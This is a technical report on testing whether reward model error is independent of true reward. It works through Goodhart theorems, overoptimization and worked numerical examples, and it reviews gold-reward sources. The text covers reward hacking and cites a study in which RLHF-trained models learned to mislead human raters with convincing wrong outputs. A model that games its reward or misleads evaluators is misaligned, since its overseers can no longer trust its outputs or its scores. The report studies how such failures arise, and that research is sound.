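# Testing whether reward model error is independent of true reward

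## The independence assumption and the terms needed to test it

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, an estimate of how good people would find the response. Developers of large language models use reward models in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a training method whose goal comes from human judgments. Training produces far more responses than people could rate, so the reward model scores them instead. These scores contain errors. Several theorems describe what happens when a developer pushes the scores up despite the errors, and the reassuring ones assume that the error is independent of the true reward, meaning that it is statistically unrelated to how good a response really is.

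### Training a reward model and optimizing against it

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, describes the usual way to train a reward model. Annotators see two responses to the same prompt and pick the better one. The developer takes a pretrained language model and replaces its final output layer with a component that outputs a single score U. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, a statistical model of paired comparisons, the probability that an annotator prefers response a to response b is σ(U(a) − U(b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). If the two scores are equal, the predicted probability is 50%, and if a scores 2 points higher, it is 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding 10 to every response's score changes no prediction,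 and a score of 3 has no meaning by itself.

Developers then optimize against the score, starting from a base policy, the model that generates responses before this optimization. The simplest method is best-of-N: generate N responses to a prompt and keep the one with the highest U. This leaves the base policy unchanged, but the selected responses have a different distribution from the base policy's. KL divergence measures the size of that difference. For an optimized distribution P and a base distribution Q, it is the sum of P(y) log(P(y)/Q(y)) over all responses y, and it is zero when the two match. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) uses the formula log N − (N − 1)/N for best-of-N. By this formula, choosing among 1,000 responses gives a KL divergence of about 6 nats (the unit when the logarithm is natural), and choosing among 60,000 gives about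 10.

Reinforcement learning changes the model's weights instead. The standard objective is to maximize E[U] − β·KL, where E denotes an average over the policy's responses and β sets the penalty for moving away from the base policy. The ideal solution multiplies the base policy's probability of each response by a factor proportional to exp(U/β). This tilt toward high-scoring responses is exponential in U and steeper when β is smaller. Practical algorithms only approximate this solution. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning uses far more KL divergence than best-of-N for a similar gain, and they advise against using KL divergence to compare the two methods. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, nevertheless fitted a single form of scaling law to both best-of-N and direct tilting, and it matched their data closely.

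Too much optimization against a reward model can make outputs worse. Gao and colleagues trained reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters to imitate a larger one, whose scores they used as the standard of quality. As they optimized against the smaller models, the larger model's score first rose and then fell. They called this overoptimization.

### The error and its tails

Let V be the true reward, meaning how good a response really is by the standard that matters, and let U be the proxy reward, the score from the reward model. The error is the difference, X = U − V, so that

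U = V + X.

The equation U = X + V holds by definition and has no content without an assumption about X. Kwa and Thomas (2023), in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, concede that X might be an unnatural quantity to single out and that the world may just contain pairs of U and V. The equation also needs U and V to be on the same scale. Adding a constant to U changes only the average error, but doubling U turns the error into 2X + V, which will generally depend on V even if X did not.

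U, V and X vary because each response is drawn at random from the base policy. Independence means that P(X ≤ x | V = v), the distribution of the error given the true reward, is the same for every v. Best-of-N compares responses to a single prompt, so independence has to hold within each prompt.

The theorems depend on how quickly extreme values become rare. The distribution of X is heavy-tailed if P(X > x) falls more slowly than any exponential as x grows, meaning that e^(cx)·P(X > x) goes to infinity for every c > 0. Otherwise it is light-tailed. The normal distribution is light-tailed. Of its draws more than 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are more than 5 above it. A Pareto distribution with P(X > x) = 1/x³ is heavy-tailed. Of its draws above 4, just over half exceed 5, and of its draws above 100, 97% exceed 101. A reward model with a limited input length cannot strictly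 have heavy-tailed scores, because it has finitely many possible inputs and therefore a highest score. In practice, the label applies when the scores get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well.

### What the theorems require

The main results come from Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. Three of their six theorems need no independence.

Theorem 1 applies to any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite average. For any target M, however high, and any allowance ε > 0, however small, there is another distribution whose average is above M and whose KL divergence from the original is below ε. The proof constructs it by moving enough probability beyond a distant threshold t that outcomes above t occur with probability c/t. This raises the average by roughly c or more. The KL divergence is about (c/t)·log[(c/t)/P(X > t)], which shrinks to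 zero as t grows because, for a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly than t. As an illustration not taken from the paper, with the Pareto distribution above, c = 10 and t = 1,000,000, the average rises by at least about 10 while the KL divergence is only about 0.0003 nats. With an exponential tail and c = 10, the same change produces a KL divergence close to 10 nats, however distant the threshold.

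By Theorem 2, light tails rule this out: if the KL divergence is bounded, so is the average, and the average returns to its starting value as the divergence goes to zero. Theorem 3 extends Theorem 1 to language models, where a policy picks one token at a time and the reward depends only on the finished text. Together, the theorems give the paper's central result. If V is light-tailed under the base policy and the error makes U heavy-tailed, there are policies for which E[U] grows without limit, the KL divergence goes to zero, and E[V] ends no higher than under the base policy. The paper's term for this is catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The argument needs no assumption about how X and V are related, because Theorem 2 limits the average of V using only V's own distribution.

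These theorems prove that such policies exist, but not that training would find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that proxy reward and KL divergence would both grow, which might let V grow too. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives a more reassuring result for best-of-N. If the tail of the proxy reward is no heavier than exp(−x^θ) for some θ > 0, as is true of many heavy-tailed distributions, the average proxy reward under best-of-N grows no faster than (log N)^(1/θ). Best-of-N therefore cannot achieve unlimited proxy reward with almost no KL divergence in these cases.

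Independence is first needed in Theorem 4, the optimistic counterpart for the KL penalty. Suppose the error X and the true reward V are both light-tailed, V has no upper limit, and the proxy reward U = X + V has a continuous distribution. Then, as β goes to zero, E[V] under the optimal policy goes to infinity. The formal statement omits independence, but the heading above it and the paper's discussion of limitations both include it, and the result can fail without it. For example, if X = −2V, then U = −V, and raising the proxy lowers the true reward.

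In the formula for the optimal policy, the factor exp(U/β) splits into exp(V/β) times exp(X/β). When X and V are independent, the second factor does not affect the distribution of V, which is the same as if the developer had optimized V itself at the same β. The error adds KL divergence without raising or lowering V. This derivation is shorter than the published proof and reveals a further condition. The average of exp(U/β) must be finite at every β, so the upper tail of U must fall faster than every exponential.

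Theorems 5 and 6 replace the KL penalty with a cruder model of optimization, a close relative of best-of-N: discard every response whose proxy reward is below a threshold t, then let t rise. Both assume that X and V are independent and that V has a finite average. In Theorem 5 the error is subexponential, a slightly stronger property than heavy-tailed, and V has a tail lighter than the error's by more than a factor of t (formally, t^p·P(V > t)/P(X > t) goes to zero for some p > 1). Then

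E[V | U ≥ t] → E[V] as t → ∞.

A response with a very large U is almost always an ordinary response with a very large error, so responses selected for high U are, on average, only as good as unselected ones.

Theorem 6 covers errors light enough that P(X > t + 1)/P(X > t) goes to zero. If V has no upper limit, then

E[V | U > t] → ∞ as t → ∞.

Under this condition, each further unit of error is so much rarer than the last that a very high U must come partly from a high V. Normally distributed error meets the condition. Exponentially distributed error is light-tailed by the definition above but doesn't meet it, because its ratio stays constant (about 0.37 when the average error is 1). Neither theorem covers this case. For example, if V is standard normal and X is an independent exponential variable with average 1, E[V | U > t] approaches 1 as t grows, rather than returning to its starting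 value of 0 or growing without bound.

Independent error can also make optimization useless but not worse than no optimization, whatever the tails of the distributions. In *Catastrophic Regressional Goodhart* (2023), the appendix to their earlier post, Kwa and Thomas prove that E[V | U ≥ t] is never below E[V]. For any fixed error x, keeping only responses with U ≥ t means keeping those with V ≥ t − x, which cannot lower the average of V, and averaging over x preserves the inequality. The same reasoning applies to best-of-N, which also favours higher U at every fixed error. An experiment in which selection on U reliably pushed V below the base policy's average would therefore refute independence. A fall from an earlier peak would not be enough, because heavy-tailed independent error also produces that.

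Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) drop the independence assumption in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*. They report that Kwa and colleagues made the assumption, as did El-Mhamdi and Hoang in an earlier analysis.

### Uncorrelated, unbiased and independent

The informal statement "the errors are unrelated to quality" can mean three things. The theorems require the strongest of these, which is much harder to check than the other two.

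Zero correlation means that there is no linear trend between the error X and the true reward V. This can hold even when the error is high for both the worst and the best responses and low for those in between, because the downward and upward trends cancel. A stricter condition is that the error averages zero at every level of true reward, E[X | V = v] = 0 for all v. Independence is stricter still, because it requires the whole distribution of the error, including its spread and extremes, to be the same at every v.

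Suppose half of all responses have V = 0 and half have V = 1. The error is equally likely to be +1 or −1 when V = 0, and +3 or −3 when V = 1. It averages zero at both levels, so its correlation with V is zero. But its spread is three times as large when V = 1, so it is not independent of V. Statisticians call such an error heteroskedastic.

The difference in error spread affects selection. The possible proxy rewards here are 1 and −1 for the bad responses and 4 and −2 for the good ones, so the highest possible score always belongs to a good response. Best-of-4 raises the average true reward from 0.5 to 0.69, and best-of-16 raises it to 0.99. If the spreads are swapped, so that the bad responses have errors of ±3 and the good ones ±1, correlation and bias are still zero, but the highest possible score, 3, always belongs to a bad response. Best-of-4 then lowers the average true reward to 0.31,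 and best-of-16 lowers it to about 0.01, far below the floor that independence would guarantee. Both reward models would pass a check for only correlation and bias.

### An assumption nobody had measured

Kwa and colleagues write that independence "seems to be violated in practice". Kwa and Thomas had already given one reason in their 2023 post: more complicated plans probably have larger effects, good or bad, and are harder to evaluate, so V and X would both vary more among such plans. They allowed for exceptions, such as formal proofs, which can be excellent and still easy to check. In *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, the 2024 post that preceded the paper, they called the assumption the weakest part of their earlier work.

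Their experiments on existing reward models examined the tails of the score distributions. They used the scores that open reward models gave to 30,000 sequences of random tokens, and the scores that one of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave to 16,000 sequences generated by the chat model Llama 7B-chat. The scores looked mostly light-tailed. These experiments could not test independence because they had no second measurement to serve as V, and X cannot be calculated without V. We can safely infer light-tailed errors from light-tailed scores only if X and V do not cancel in the extremes. Independence would rule out such cancellation, which the paper describes only as unusual.

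The results of Gao and colleagues are more direct evidence, but they do not settle the question. Their paper contains an early version of the independence model, with the larger reward model's score in the role of V. If V and X are independent and normally distributed, each extra unit of U brings, on average, Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)) extra units of V. For example, when V has four times the variance of X, V rises by an average of four fifths of a unit. This fraction is always positive, so V should keep rising with U. In their data V rose and then fell, and they concluded that either the noise did not have the assumed distribution or some other process was at work. Kwa and colleagues favour dependence between error and true reward as the explanation, but they also mention that the reward models in those experiments may have had heavy-tailed errors. Either explanation is consistent with average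 reward rising and then falling. To tell them apart, researchers need to score the same responses with both the proxy and a credible measure of true reward, then check whether the distribution of the difference changes with V.

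## What theory says about errors that depend on true reward

Errors can depend on true reward in many ways, and some leave the result of optimization unchanged or improve it. A useful test has to detect the kinds of dependence that make the result worse. For optimization with a KL penalty, we can distinguish these from the others with one formula.

### The conditional exponential moment

At the KL-penalized optimum, the factor exp(U/β) splits into exp(V/β) and exp(X/β). Responses with the same true reward v share the first part and differ in the second. Averaging over them gives the new distribution of true reward:

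new density of V at v ∝ p(v) · exp(v/β) · E[exp(X/β) | V = v],

where p(v) is the density under the base policy. The last factor is the conditional exponential moment of the error, and the error affects the distribution of V only through it. Independence makes it constant in v, so it drops out. If it falls as v rises, the average true reward ends up lower than if the developer had optimized V directly, and if it rises with v, the average ends up higher.

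Conversely, if the factor is finite and constant in v for every β in some interval, the error must have the same distribution at every level of true reward, because exponential moments on an interval determine a distribution. At a single β, the factor can be constant even when the error depends on true reward, because different kinds of dependence can cancel. For example, a normal error with variance σ²(v) and mean −σ²(v)/(2β) has a factor of exactly 1 at that β, however much σ²(v) varies with v.

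When the error's tails are light enough, the logarithm of the factor expands as

log E[exp(X/β) | V = v] = m(v)/β + σ²(v)/(2β²) + k(v)/(6β³) + …,

where m(v), σ²(v) and k(v) are the mean, variance and third central moment (a measure of asymmetry) of the error among responses with true reward v. Under a strong penalty, when β is large, the first term dominates, and a check for bias at different levels of V would catch most of what matters. As β falls, differences in spread start to count, then differences in asymmetry, and eventually the far tail. For normal errors the series stops after the variance.

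By the same formula, as 1/β increases, expected true reward E[V] changes at a rate equal to the covariance of U and V under the current optimized policy, which is Var(V) + Cov(X, V). This covariance changes as the policy moves and can turn negative, so a positive correlation between proxy and true reward under the base policy guarantees only that the first small step of optimization helps.

*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) derives the factor in a slightly different form. Gans writes the proxy as U = αV + (1 − α)s, where V is the probability that a response is acceptable, s is a spurious feature that the preference data reward, and α is between 0 and 1. The error is then X = (1 − α)(s − V). Proposition 6 multiplies p(v) by exp(αv/β) and by E[exp((1 − α)s/β) | V = v]. The product of these two terms equals exp(v/β) · E[exp(X/β) | V = v], so the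 two formulas agree.

An example in the paper has three possible responses, with α = 0.6:

| Base probability | V | s | U | X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.62 | −0.28 |
| 0.49 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.48 | −0.12 |
| 0.02 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.64 | +0.24 |

Under the base policy, the average of V is 0.743, and U and V are positively correlated. As β goes to zero, the policy puts all its probability on the third response and the average of V falls to 0.4. Gans gives only these endpoints, but the formula also gives the values between them. As β decreases, the average of V first climbs to about 0.86, near β = 0.035. It drops below its starting value only when β is under about 0.008, so a developer who stopped at a moderate β would see nothing wrong.

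Other selection methods replace the exponential with another function of U. Keeping only responses with U ≥ t multiplies p(v) by P(X ≥ t − v | V = v). Best-of-N multiplies it by the average of N·F(v + X)^(N−1) over responses with V = v, where F(u) is the fraction of base-policy responses that score below u. All three methods depend on the distribution of the error at each level of true reward, though they weight different parts of it.

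### Dependence that only changes the scale

If the spurious feature s in Gans's model is independent of V, the error (1 − α)(s − V) still depends on V because it contains V. But after optimization, the density of V is proportional to p(v)·exp(αv/β), as if the developer had optimized V itself with a penalty of β/α. Dividing the proxy U by α would make the error independent of V. This dependence comes from measuring U and V on different scales, and a smaller β compensates for it.

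The same is true when V and X are jointly normal, a case that Majka and El-Mhamdi analyse. Let both have mean zero, with Var(V) = a, Var(X) = b and Cov(V, X) = c. Then

E[V | U = u] = u · (a + c)/(a + b + 2c).

Their lemma shows that the average of V among all responses with U above a high threshold is close to the same multiple of the threshold. With c = 0 the multiple is a/(a + b), the fraction from the independence model of Gao and colleagues. Their full formula allows nonzero means:

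E[V | U = u] = E[V] + (u − E[V] − E[X]) · Var(V)/(Var(V) + Var(X)).

Gao and colleagues also prove that this holds approximately when V is normal and the independent error has any continuous distribution confined to a narrow range.

In the jointly normal case, the error equals (c/a)·V plus noise that is independent of V. The proxy is therefore (1 + c/a)·V plus independent noise, and dividing it by 1 + c/a makes the error independent of V, provided that this number is positive. When c < −a, it is negative and the multiple of u is too, so raising the proxy lowers the true reward. Since a covariance cannot exceed √(ab) in size, this requires b > a, meaning that the error varies more than the true reward. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume a > b, which rules this case out. U and V are negatively correlated exactly when c < −a, so such a reward model would rank responses worse than chance, and developers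 would notice before optimizing against it.

Whether a milder covariance helps or hurts depends on whether V is compared per unit of proxy reward or at a fixed KL divergence. With a = 4 and b = 1, a one-unit increase in proxy reward comes with an average increase in V of 1 if c = −1, 0.8 if c = 0 and 0.71 if c = 1, so negative covariance looks best. At a fixed KL divergence, the order reverses. Under the KL-penalized optimum, E[V] equals √(2·KL) times (a + c)/√(a + b + 2c), which at 2 nats gives 3.46, 3.58 and 3.78 for the same values of c. The second comparison is more useful because rescaling the proxy does not change it.

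Joint normality also makes E[V | U = u] a straight line in u, so it cannot rise and then fall. The rise and fall that Gao and colleagues measured therefore requires either heavy tails or more complicated dependence. They expect most of it to come from responses unlike those in the reward model's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep giving longer answers higher scores after extra length has stopped helping.

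### Errors with uneven spread

Differences in the error's spread can produce a rise and fall without any bias or heavy tails. Let V be 0 or 1 with equal odds. Let the error be normal with mean 0, with variance 4 when V = 0 and variance 1 when V = 1. The exponential moment of a normal variable with mean 0 and variance σ² is exp(σ²/(2β²)), so the factor is exp(2/β²) for the bad responses and exp(0.5/β²) for the good ones. The odds that an optimized response has V = 1 are

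exp(1/β − 1.5/β²).

The values in the table are calculated from this formula, not measured in an experiment. The last column shows what would happen if the error had the same variance at both levels.

| β | Average U | KL divergence (nats) | P(V = 1) | P(V = 1), independent error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no optimization | 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 0.14 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 1.5 | 2.2 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.66 |
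| 1 | 3.2 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.73 |
| 0.5 | 7.9 | 8.5 | 0.02 | 0.88 |

As β falls, the proxy reward keeps rising, while the true reward peaks at β = 3 and then collapses. In the exponent, the benefit of a higher V scales with 1/β and the harm from the wider error scales with 1/β², so the harm always exceeds the benefit once β is small enough. More generally, if the good responses are better by Δ and the bad ones have an error variance larger by D, the true reward peaks at β = D/Δ and returns to its starting value at half that β. If the good responses have the wider error instead, the dependence increases the true reward. With the two variances swapped, P(V = 1) at β = 1 is 0.92, compared with 0.73 for independent error.

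*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) proves a corresponding result for best-of-N. When V is bounded and the error is normal and independent, the average true reward never falls as N grows, and approaches the highest possible value of V. Proposition 3.4 keeps the errors normal but lets their standard deviation σ(v) vary continuously with v. If σ(v) is largest at a single level of V, the true reward under best-of-N converges to that level as N goes to infinity, even if the level is low.

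The proof compares how well different values of V explain an extreme score u. The log-density of a score u given V = v is, apart from a term that does not involve u,

−(u − v)²/(2σ²(v)) = −u²/(2σ²(v)) + uv/σ²(v) − v²/(2σ²(v)).

The first term of the numerator grows like u² and depends on the true reward v only through the spread of the error. The second term grows like u and is the first in which v itself appears. At extreme scores the u² term dominates and gives the most weight to the values of v with the widest error. When the spread is constant, the u² term is the same for every v, so the second term gives the most weight to the highest true reward.

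In the two-level example above, 70% of the responses that score 1.33 are good. The share falls to 50% at a score of 2.85, 14% at 4, and below 0.1% at 6. About 1.2% of the base policy's responses score above 4, so the winner of a best-of-100 selection usually does too. Gui and colleagues give another example, U = V(1 + ε) with ε normal, in which the spread of the error is proportional to the size of the true reward V. If V ranges from −3 to 2, the true reward of the best-of-N response converges to −3, the worst possible value, as N grows.

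### A counterexample with the wrong limit

Kwa and colleagues warn that their theorems become false if independence is weakened in the obvious ways, and a footnote gives a counterexample in which the error's variance depends on V. V is standard normal. The error is normal with mean 0 and variance 4 when V is between −1 and 1, and zero otherwise. The error is therefore unbiased and light-tailed at every level of V. According to the footnote, E[V | U ≥ t] goes to 0 as t grows, whereas under independence it would go to infinity.

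The limit appears to be 1 instead. A response can reach a high threshold t in two ways. It can have V ≥ t and no error, or it can have V between −1 and 1 and a large error. The second way is far more common because the error has twice the standard deviation of V. At t = 10 it is more common by a factor of over 10¹⁶. So nearly all the selected responses come from the noisy band, as the footnote implies. Within the band, though, the responses are not equally likely to pass. One with V = 1 needs an error of at least t − 1, and one with V = −1 needs at least t + 1. At t = 10 the first is about 180 times as likely to pass as the second, and the ratio grows without limit as t rises. Selection therefore pushes V to the top of the band. Numerical integration gives these averages:

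| Threshold t | 1 | 4 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E[V given U ≥ t] | 0.74 | 0.32 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.96 |

The limit would be 0 only if selection left the distribution within the band unchanged, which happens with heavy-tailed errors but not with normal ones. A small change to the example, giving the normal error a standard deviation of 2·exp(−V²), does produce the printed limit. The error's spread then has a single peak at V = 0, and E[V | U ≥ t] goes to 0 by the same reasoning as in Proposition 3.4.

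The footnote still serves its purpose after the correction. Independent light-tailed error, as in Theorem 6, would let V grow without bound, but here the average of V is at most 1 in the limit, even though the error is unbiased at every level. In the corrected numbers, the average of V falls by more than half between t = 1 and t = 4 and then recovers, so anyone who stopped an experiment at t = 4 would predict the wrong trend.

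### Errors with uneven tails

A test that compares only means and variances can miss the worst cases. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, construct an example in which the error X has mean zero and the same variance at every level of true reward V, but the expected true reward E[V | U ≥ t] goes to minus infinity as t grows. V is never positive, and −V follows an exponential distribution. The error has a power-law tail that gets heavier as V decreases, with P(X > x) falling like 1/x⁴ at V = 0, 1/x^3.5 at V = −1, and 1/x^3.1 at V = −9. At each level, one negative error value with a suitable probability brings the mean back to zero, and rescaling equalizes the variance. Since the worst responses have the heaviest tails, the highest scores come increasingly from very bad responses.

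This limit can lie far beyond any practical amount of selection. Responses near V = −9 are e⁹, or about 8,000, times rarer than those near V = 0. Ignoring constants, their heavier tail makes up for this only when x^0.9 exceeds 8,000, where x is the error divided by its typical scale. That requires errors around 22,000 times the typical scale, and fewer than one response in 10¹⁷ at V = 0 has an error that large. The drift toward mildly bad responses starts much sooner, at errors of about 7 times the typical scale for V = −1. An experiment of realistic size could look for that smaller shift.

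Majka and El-Mhamdi study an example in which the dependence itself creates the heavy tail. V follows an exponential distribution with mean 1, and for x ≥ η

P(X > x | V = v) = exp(−v·[(x/η)^p − 1]),

where η > 0 sets the scale and p > 1. At any fixed v above zero, this tail falls faster than an exponential, so the error is light-tailed. But it falls more slowly when v is small, and averaging over V gives P(X > x) = (η/x)^p, a heavy-tailed Pareto distribution. Large errors occur almost only when the true reward is close to zero, its lowest possible value. As a result, E[V | U > t] is approximately (η/t)^p for large t. With η = 1 and p = 2, responses scoring above 30 have an average V of about 0.001, compared with 1 for all responses.

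If the error had the same Pareto distribution but were independent of V, Theorem 5 of Kwa and colleagues would apply, and the average of V would return to 1, making the optimization useless. Because the error depends on V, the optimization is harmful instead. The dependence also reverses the usual effect of tail weight. A larger p makes the pooled error lighter-tailed, but V falls faster because reaching a given score then requires a smaller V. Someone who examined only the pooled errors would get the direction of this effect wrong and miss that the error is light-tailed at every level of V.

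A weak or negative correlation between the score U and the true reward V among the top-scoring responses also doesn't prove that the error depends on V, because selecting for high scores can produce one even when the error is independent. El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that if V is uniform between 0 and 1 and the error is independent with a power-law tail, U and V become negatively correlated among the highest-scoring responses. To pass a threshold t, a response with true reward v needs an error of at least t − v. For a power law, the average amount by which the error exceeds this minimum is proportional to t − v, so it is larger for worse responses. Among the responses that pass, the worse ones therefore have higher scores on average. In the jointly normal case, Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the correlation among selected responses goes to zero while the average of V goes to infinity, which they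 call benign, so a correlation near zero doesn't mean that optimization has stopped working.

Gui and colleagues note that when true reward has only two values, such as correct and incorrect, Bayes' rule gives the odds that an answer with score u is correct. These equal the base policy's odds of a correct answer multiplied by the ratio of the score's density among correct answers to its density among incorrect ones. This requires no assumption about the error. If the ratio goes to zero at high scores, best-of-N eventually selects only wrong answers. For densities whose logarithms fall like a power of the score, best-of-N eventually selects the answer type with the heavier tail. If the tails have the same shape, it selects the type with the wider spread, and if the spreads are also equal, the type with the higher typical score. Best-of-N can therefore end up selecting wrong answers even when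 the reward model scores correct answers higher on average.

### Errors that do no harm or even help

The analysis so far has assumed ideal optimization, meaning either the exact optimum for a given β or selection from a fixed policy. Real training also depends on the path the policy takes. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses policy gradient, the family of reinforcement learning methods that developers mostly use for language models. Its model has one prompt, a finite set of responses and exact gradients. In the simplest version, each response y has a logit, a number that sets its probability relative to the others. Training changes this logit at the rate π(y)·(U(y) − E[U]), where π(y) is the current probability of y, U(y) is its proxy reward and E[U] is the policy's current average proxy reward.

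Two kinds of error have little effect. A response that scores below the policy's initial average generally loses probability, and it matters little whether its score is slightly or far too low, unless it was the best response available. Errors on responses that the base policy almost never produces also have little effect, because the rate contains π(y). The paper proves that if the proxy is wrong only on such responses, training on the proxy and training on the true reward produce nearly the same policy up to a given time. But the maximum base probability for which this holds shrinks exponentially with training time. This agrees with Gans's example, in which a response with a base probability of 2% is harmless at first and takes over only under strong optimization.

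Some errors speed up training. Suppose the best response has a true reward of 1 and is rare under the base policy, a mediocre response has a true reward of 0.8 and is common, and all others have −1. When the proxy equals the true reward, the mediocre response gains probability faster than the best one, because the rate of gain includes a factor of π(y), the response's current probability. The policy concentrates on the mediocre response, the gradient nearly vanishes, and training stalls. Shang and colleagues prove that the delay can be arbitrarily long if the best response starts out rare enough. If the proxy instead gives the mediocre response −1, an error of −1.8, the policy moves directly to the best response. The reverse error is harmful because giving a common but bad response a middling proxy reward can stall training, even when the best response still has the highest score.

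They tested a practical version of this on the language model Qwen3-1.7B, with prompts that imposed two constraints on the response. When one constraint was much easier than the other, giving half credit for each could lead the model to learn only the easier one, while rewarding only responses that met both could lead it to learn both. But in some other cases with one easy and one hard constraint, half credit worked and the all-or-nothing reward failed.

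A similar classification follows from the KL-penalized optimum, without any training path, though it is not in their paper. Raising the score of a single response y by a small amount changes the average true reward at the rate

(1/β) · π(y) · (V(y) − E[V]),

where π and E[V] refer to the optimized policy. Overrating a response hurts if the response is worse than what the policy already produces on average, and helps if it is better. Underrating has the opposite effects. The same error can therefore help at one β and hurt at another, because E[V] changes with β. A test that rejects independence does not show by itself that optimization will do harm. For that, an experimenter needs to know which responses the reward model overrates and how likely the optimized policy is to produce them.

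How much this matters for real reward models is less clear. Ranking accuracy is the share of comparisons that a reward model gets right. Shang and colleagues modified it to ignore mistakes in which every worse response scores below the policy's average. They trained four language models against each of 13 reward models and used a separate reward model as the gold standard. The modified measure usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4.

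## Obtaining a gold reward and computing the error

An experimenter cannot calculate the error X from proxy scores alone, even with many reward models. Afrin and Shihab (2026) show why in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*. If a quantity h averages zero over the responses to a prompt, adding h to V and subtracting it from every model's error leaves all the scores unchanged. Without further assumptions, the scores therefore cannot reveal an error that all the models share. The experimenter needs a gold reward G, a separate measurement that stands in for V, so that the residual U − G estimates the error. The main sources of gold reward are human ratings, larger reward models, and tasks with answers that a program can check.

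### Human ratings

Reward models are meant to predict human judgment, so human ratings are the most direct gold reward. They are also the most expensive to collect in quantity. A single choice between two responses gives little information about how far apart they are. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce model, if one response has a reward 0.5 higher than the other, annotators choose it 62% of the time. Measuring that gap with a standard error of 0.25 takes about 70 judgments of the same pair.

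Numerical ratings give more information per judgment. Choi, Nam and Lee (2026), in *Predicting Human-Gain Curves under Local Proxy Optimization from Repeated Ratings*, used existing datasets in which several people had rated the same texts, such as summaries and translations. In some experiments, one person's ratings served as the proxy and the average of the other people's ratings as the gold reward. In others, a language model or a reward model supplied the proxy scores. For new data, rating 300 responses a second time takes 300 more judgments, which the experimenter can reuse for other proxies. They also estimated how quickly the gains from optimization level off, and on a dataset of summaries, a second expert rating cut the error in that estimate by about 30%.

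Individual judgments are noisy. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response in 68% of them. If each person had a stable preference and departed from it at random, independently in each session, about one choice in five would have been wrong. Clearer instructions help only partly. In *Multimodal RewardBench* (2025), a benchmark for reward models that also handle images, three annotators judged each response. All three agreed on correctness for 61% of responses before the researchers improved the instructions and 75% afterwards. Some disagreement may not be noise. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a large effort to collect preference data, concludes that some preferences are inherently ill-defined or not universal. In such cases there may be no single V to measure.

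Averaging more ratings reduces random noise but not the errors that raters share, and a reward model trained on human choices can learn those same errors. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024) measured how often people misjudged a model's outputs before and after RLHF. Their error rate rose from 42.9% to 58.5% on question answering with a task-specific reward model, and from 31.3% to 45.7% on programming. People accepted more wrong outputs because the outputs had become more convincing. If the raters and the proxy overrate the same convincing mistakes, the overrating cancels in U − G, and the residual misses some of the proxy's most harmful errors.

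### A larger reward model

A gold reward model needs only computing time, so it can score far more responses than people could rate. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) used each of three policies to generate 256 responses to each of 1,000 prompts, then scored the 768,000 responses with two gold models.

A fixed gold model also gives a response the same score every time. If the experimenter defines V as that score, as Gao and colleagues did, the gold reward has no noise and the residual is the exact error relative to the gold model. Gao and colleagues warn that the results might not carry over to human judgment, because different reward models' scores are substantially correlated. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, reversing a different share of the training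 labels for each. Each model in turn served as gold for the other nine, which gave 90 pairs of proxy and gold. Any error that all ten inherited from the Llama model cancels out of the residual in every pair.

Wang and colleagues used more varied models, with proxies from three model families and a gold reward that averaged two larger reward models, one built on Qwen and one on Llama. The two gold scores had a correlation of 0.925, so error would account for only about 7.5% of the variance of each score if the gold models' errors were independent. But both models belong to the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, so they may share errors, which would also raise the correlation. Two language-model judges from another family agreed with the gold reward on about 86% of pairs, while the two gold models agreed with each other on 91%.

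*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that different language models' errors are substantially correlated, and more so for more accurate models. Choosing a more accurate gold model therefore does not guarantee that its errors will be more independent of the reward model's.

Wang and colleagues also found that proxies rated responses from their own family about 0.1 standard deviations higher, relative to gold, than proxies from other families did. If one family also produces better responses than another, error and quality will be correlated in a candidate pool that mixes them, even if they are uncorrelated within each family. Drawing every response from a single base policy avoids this problem.

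### Tasks with checkable answers

In mathematics and programming, a program can check a response by comparing its final answer with a reference or running its code against tests. This takes very little compute per response once the reference answers or tests exist. However, it reduces V to correct or incorrect and ignores everything else people might value, so a correct answer reached through faulty reasoning gets the full reward.

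Checkers make mistakes too, and whether they tend to accept wrong answers or reject correct ones depends on the type of checker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, reports that rule-based checkers almost never accept a wrong answer in mathematics but reject 7% to 14% of correct ones on average, and 42% to 65% on general science questions. Tests of computer code tend to be too lenient. For 28.5% of the tasks sampled from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs, an automated search found an incorrect repair that passed the tests.

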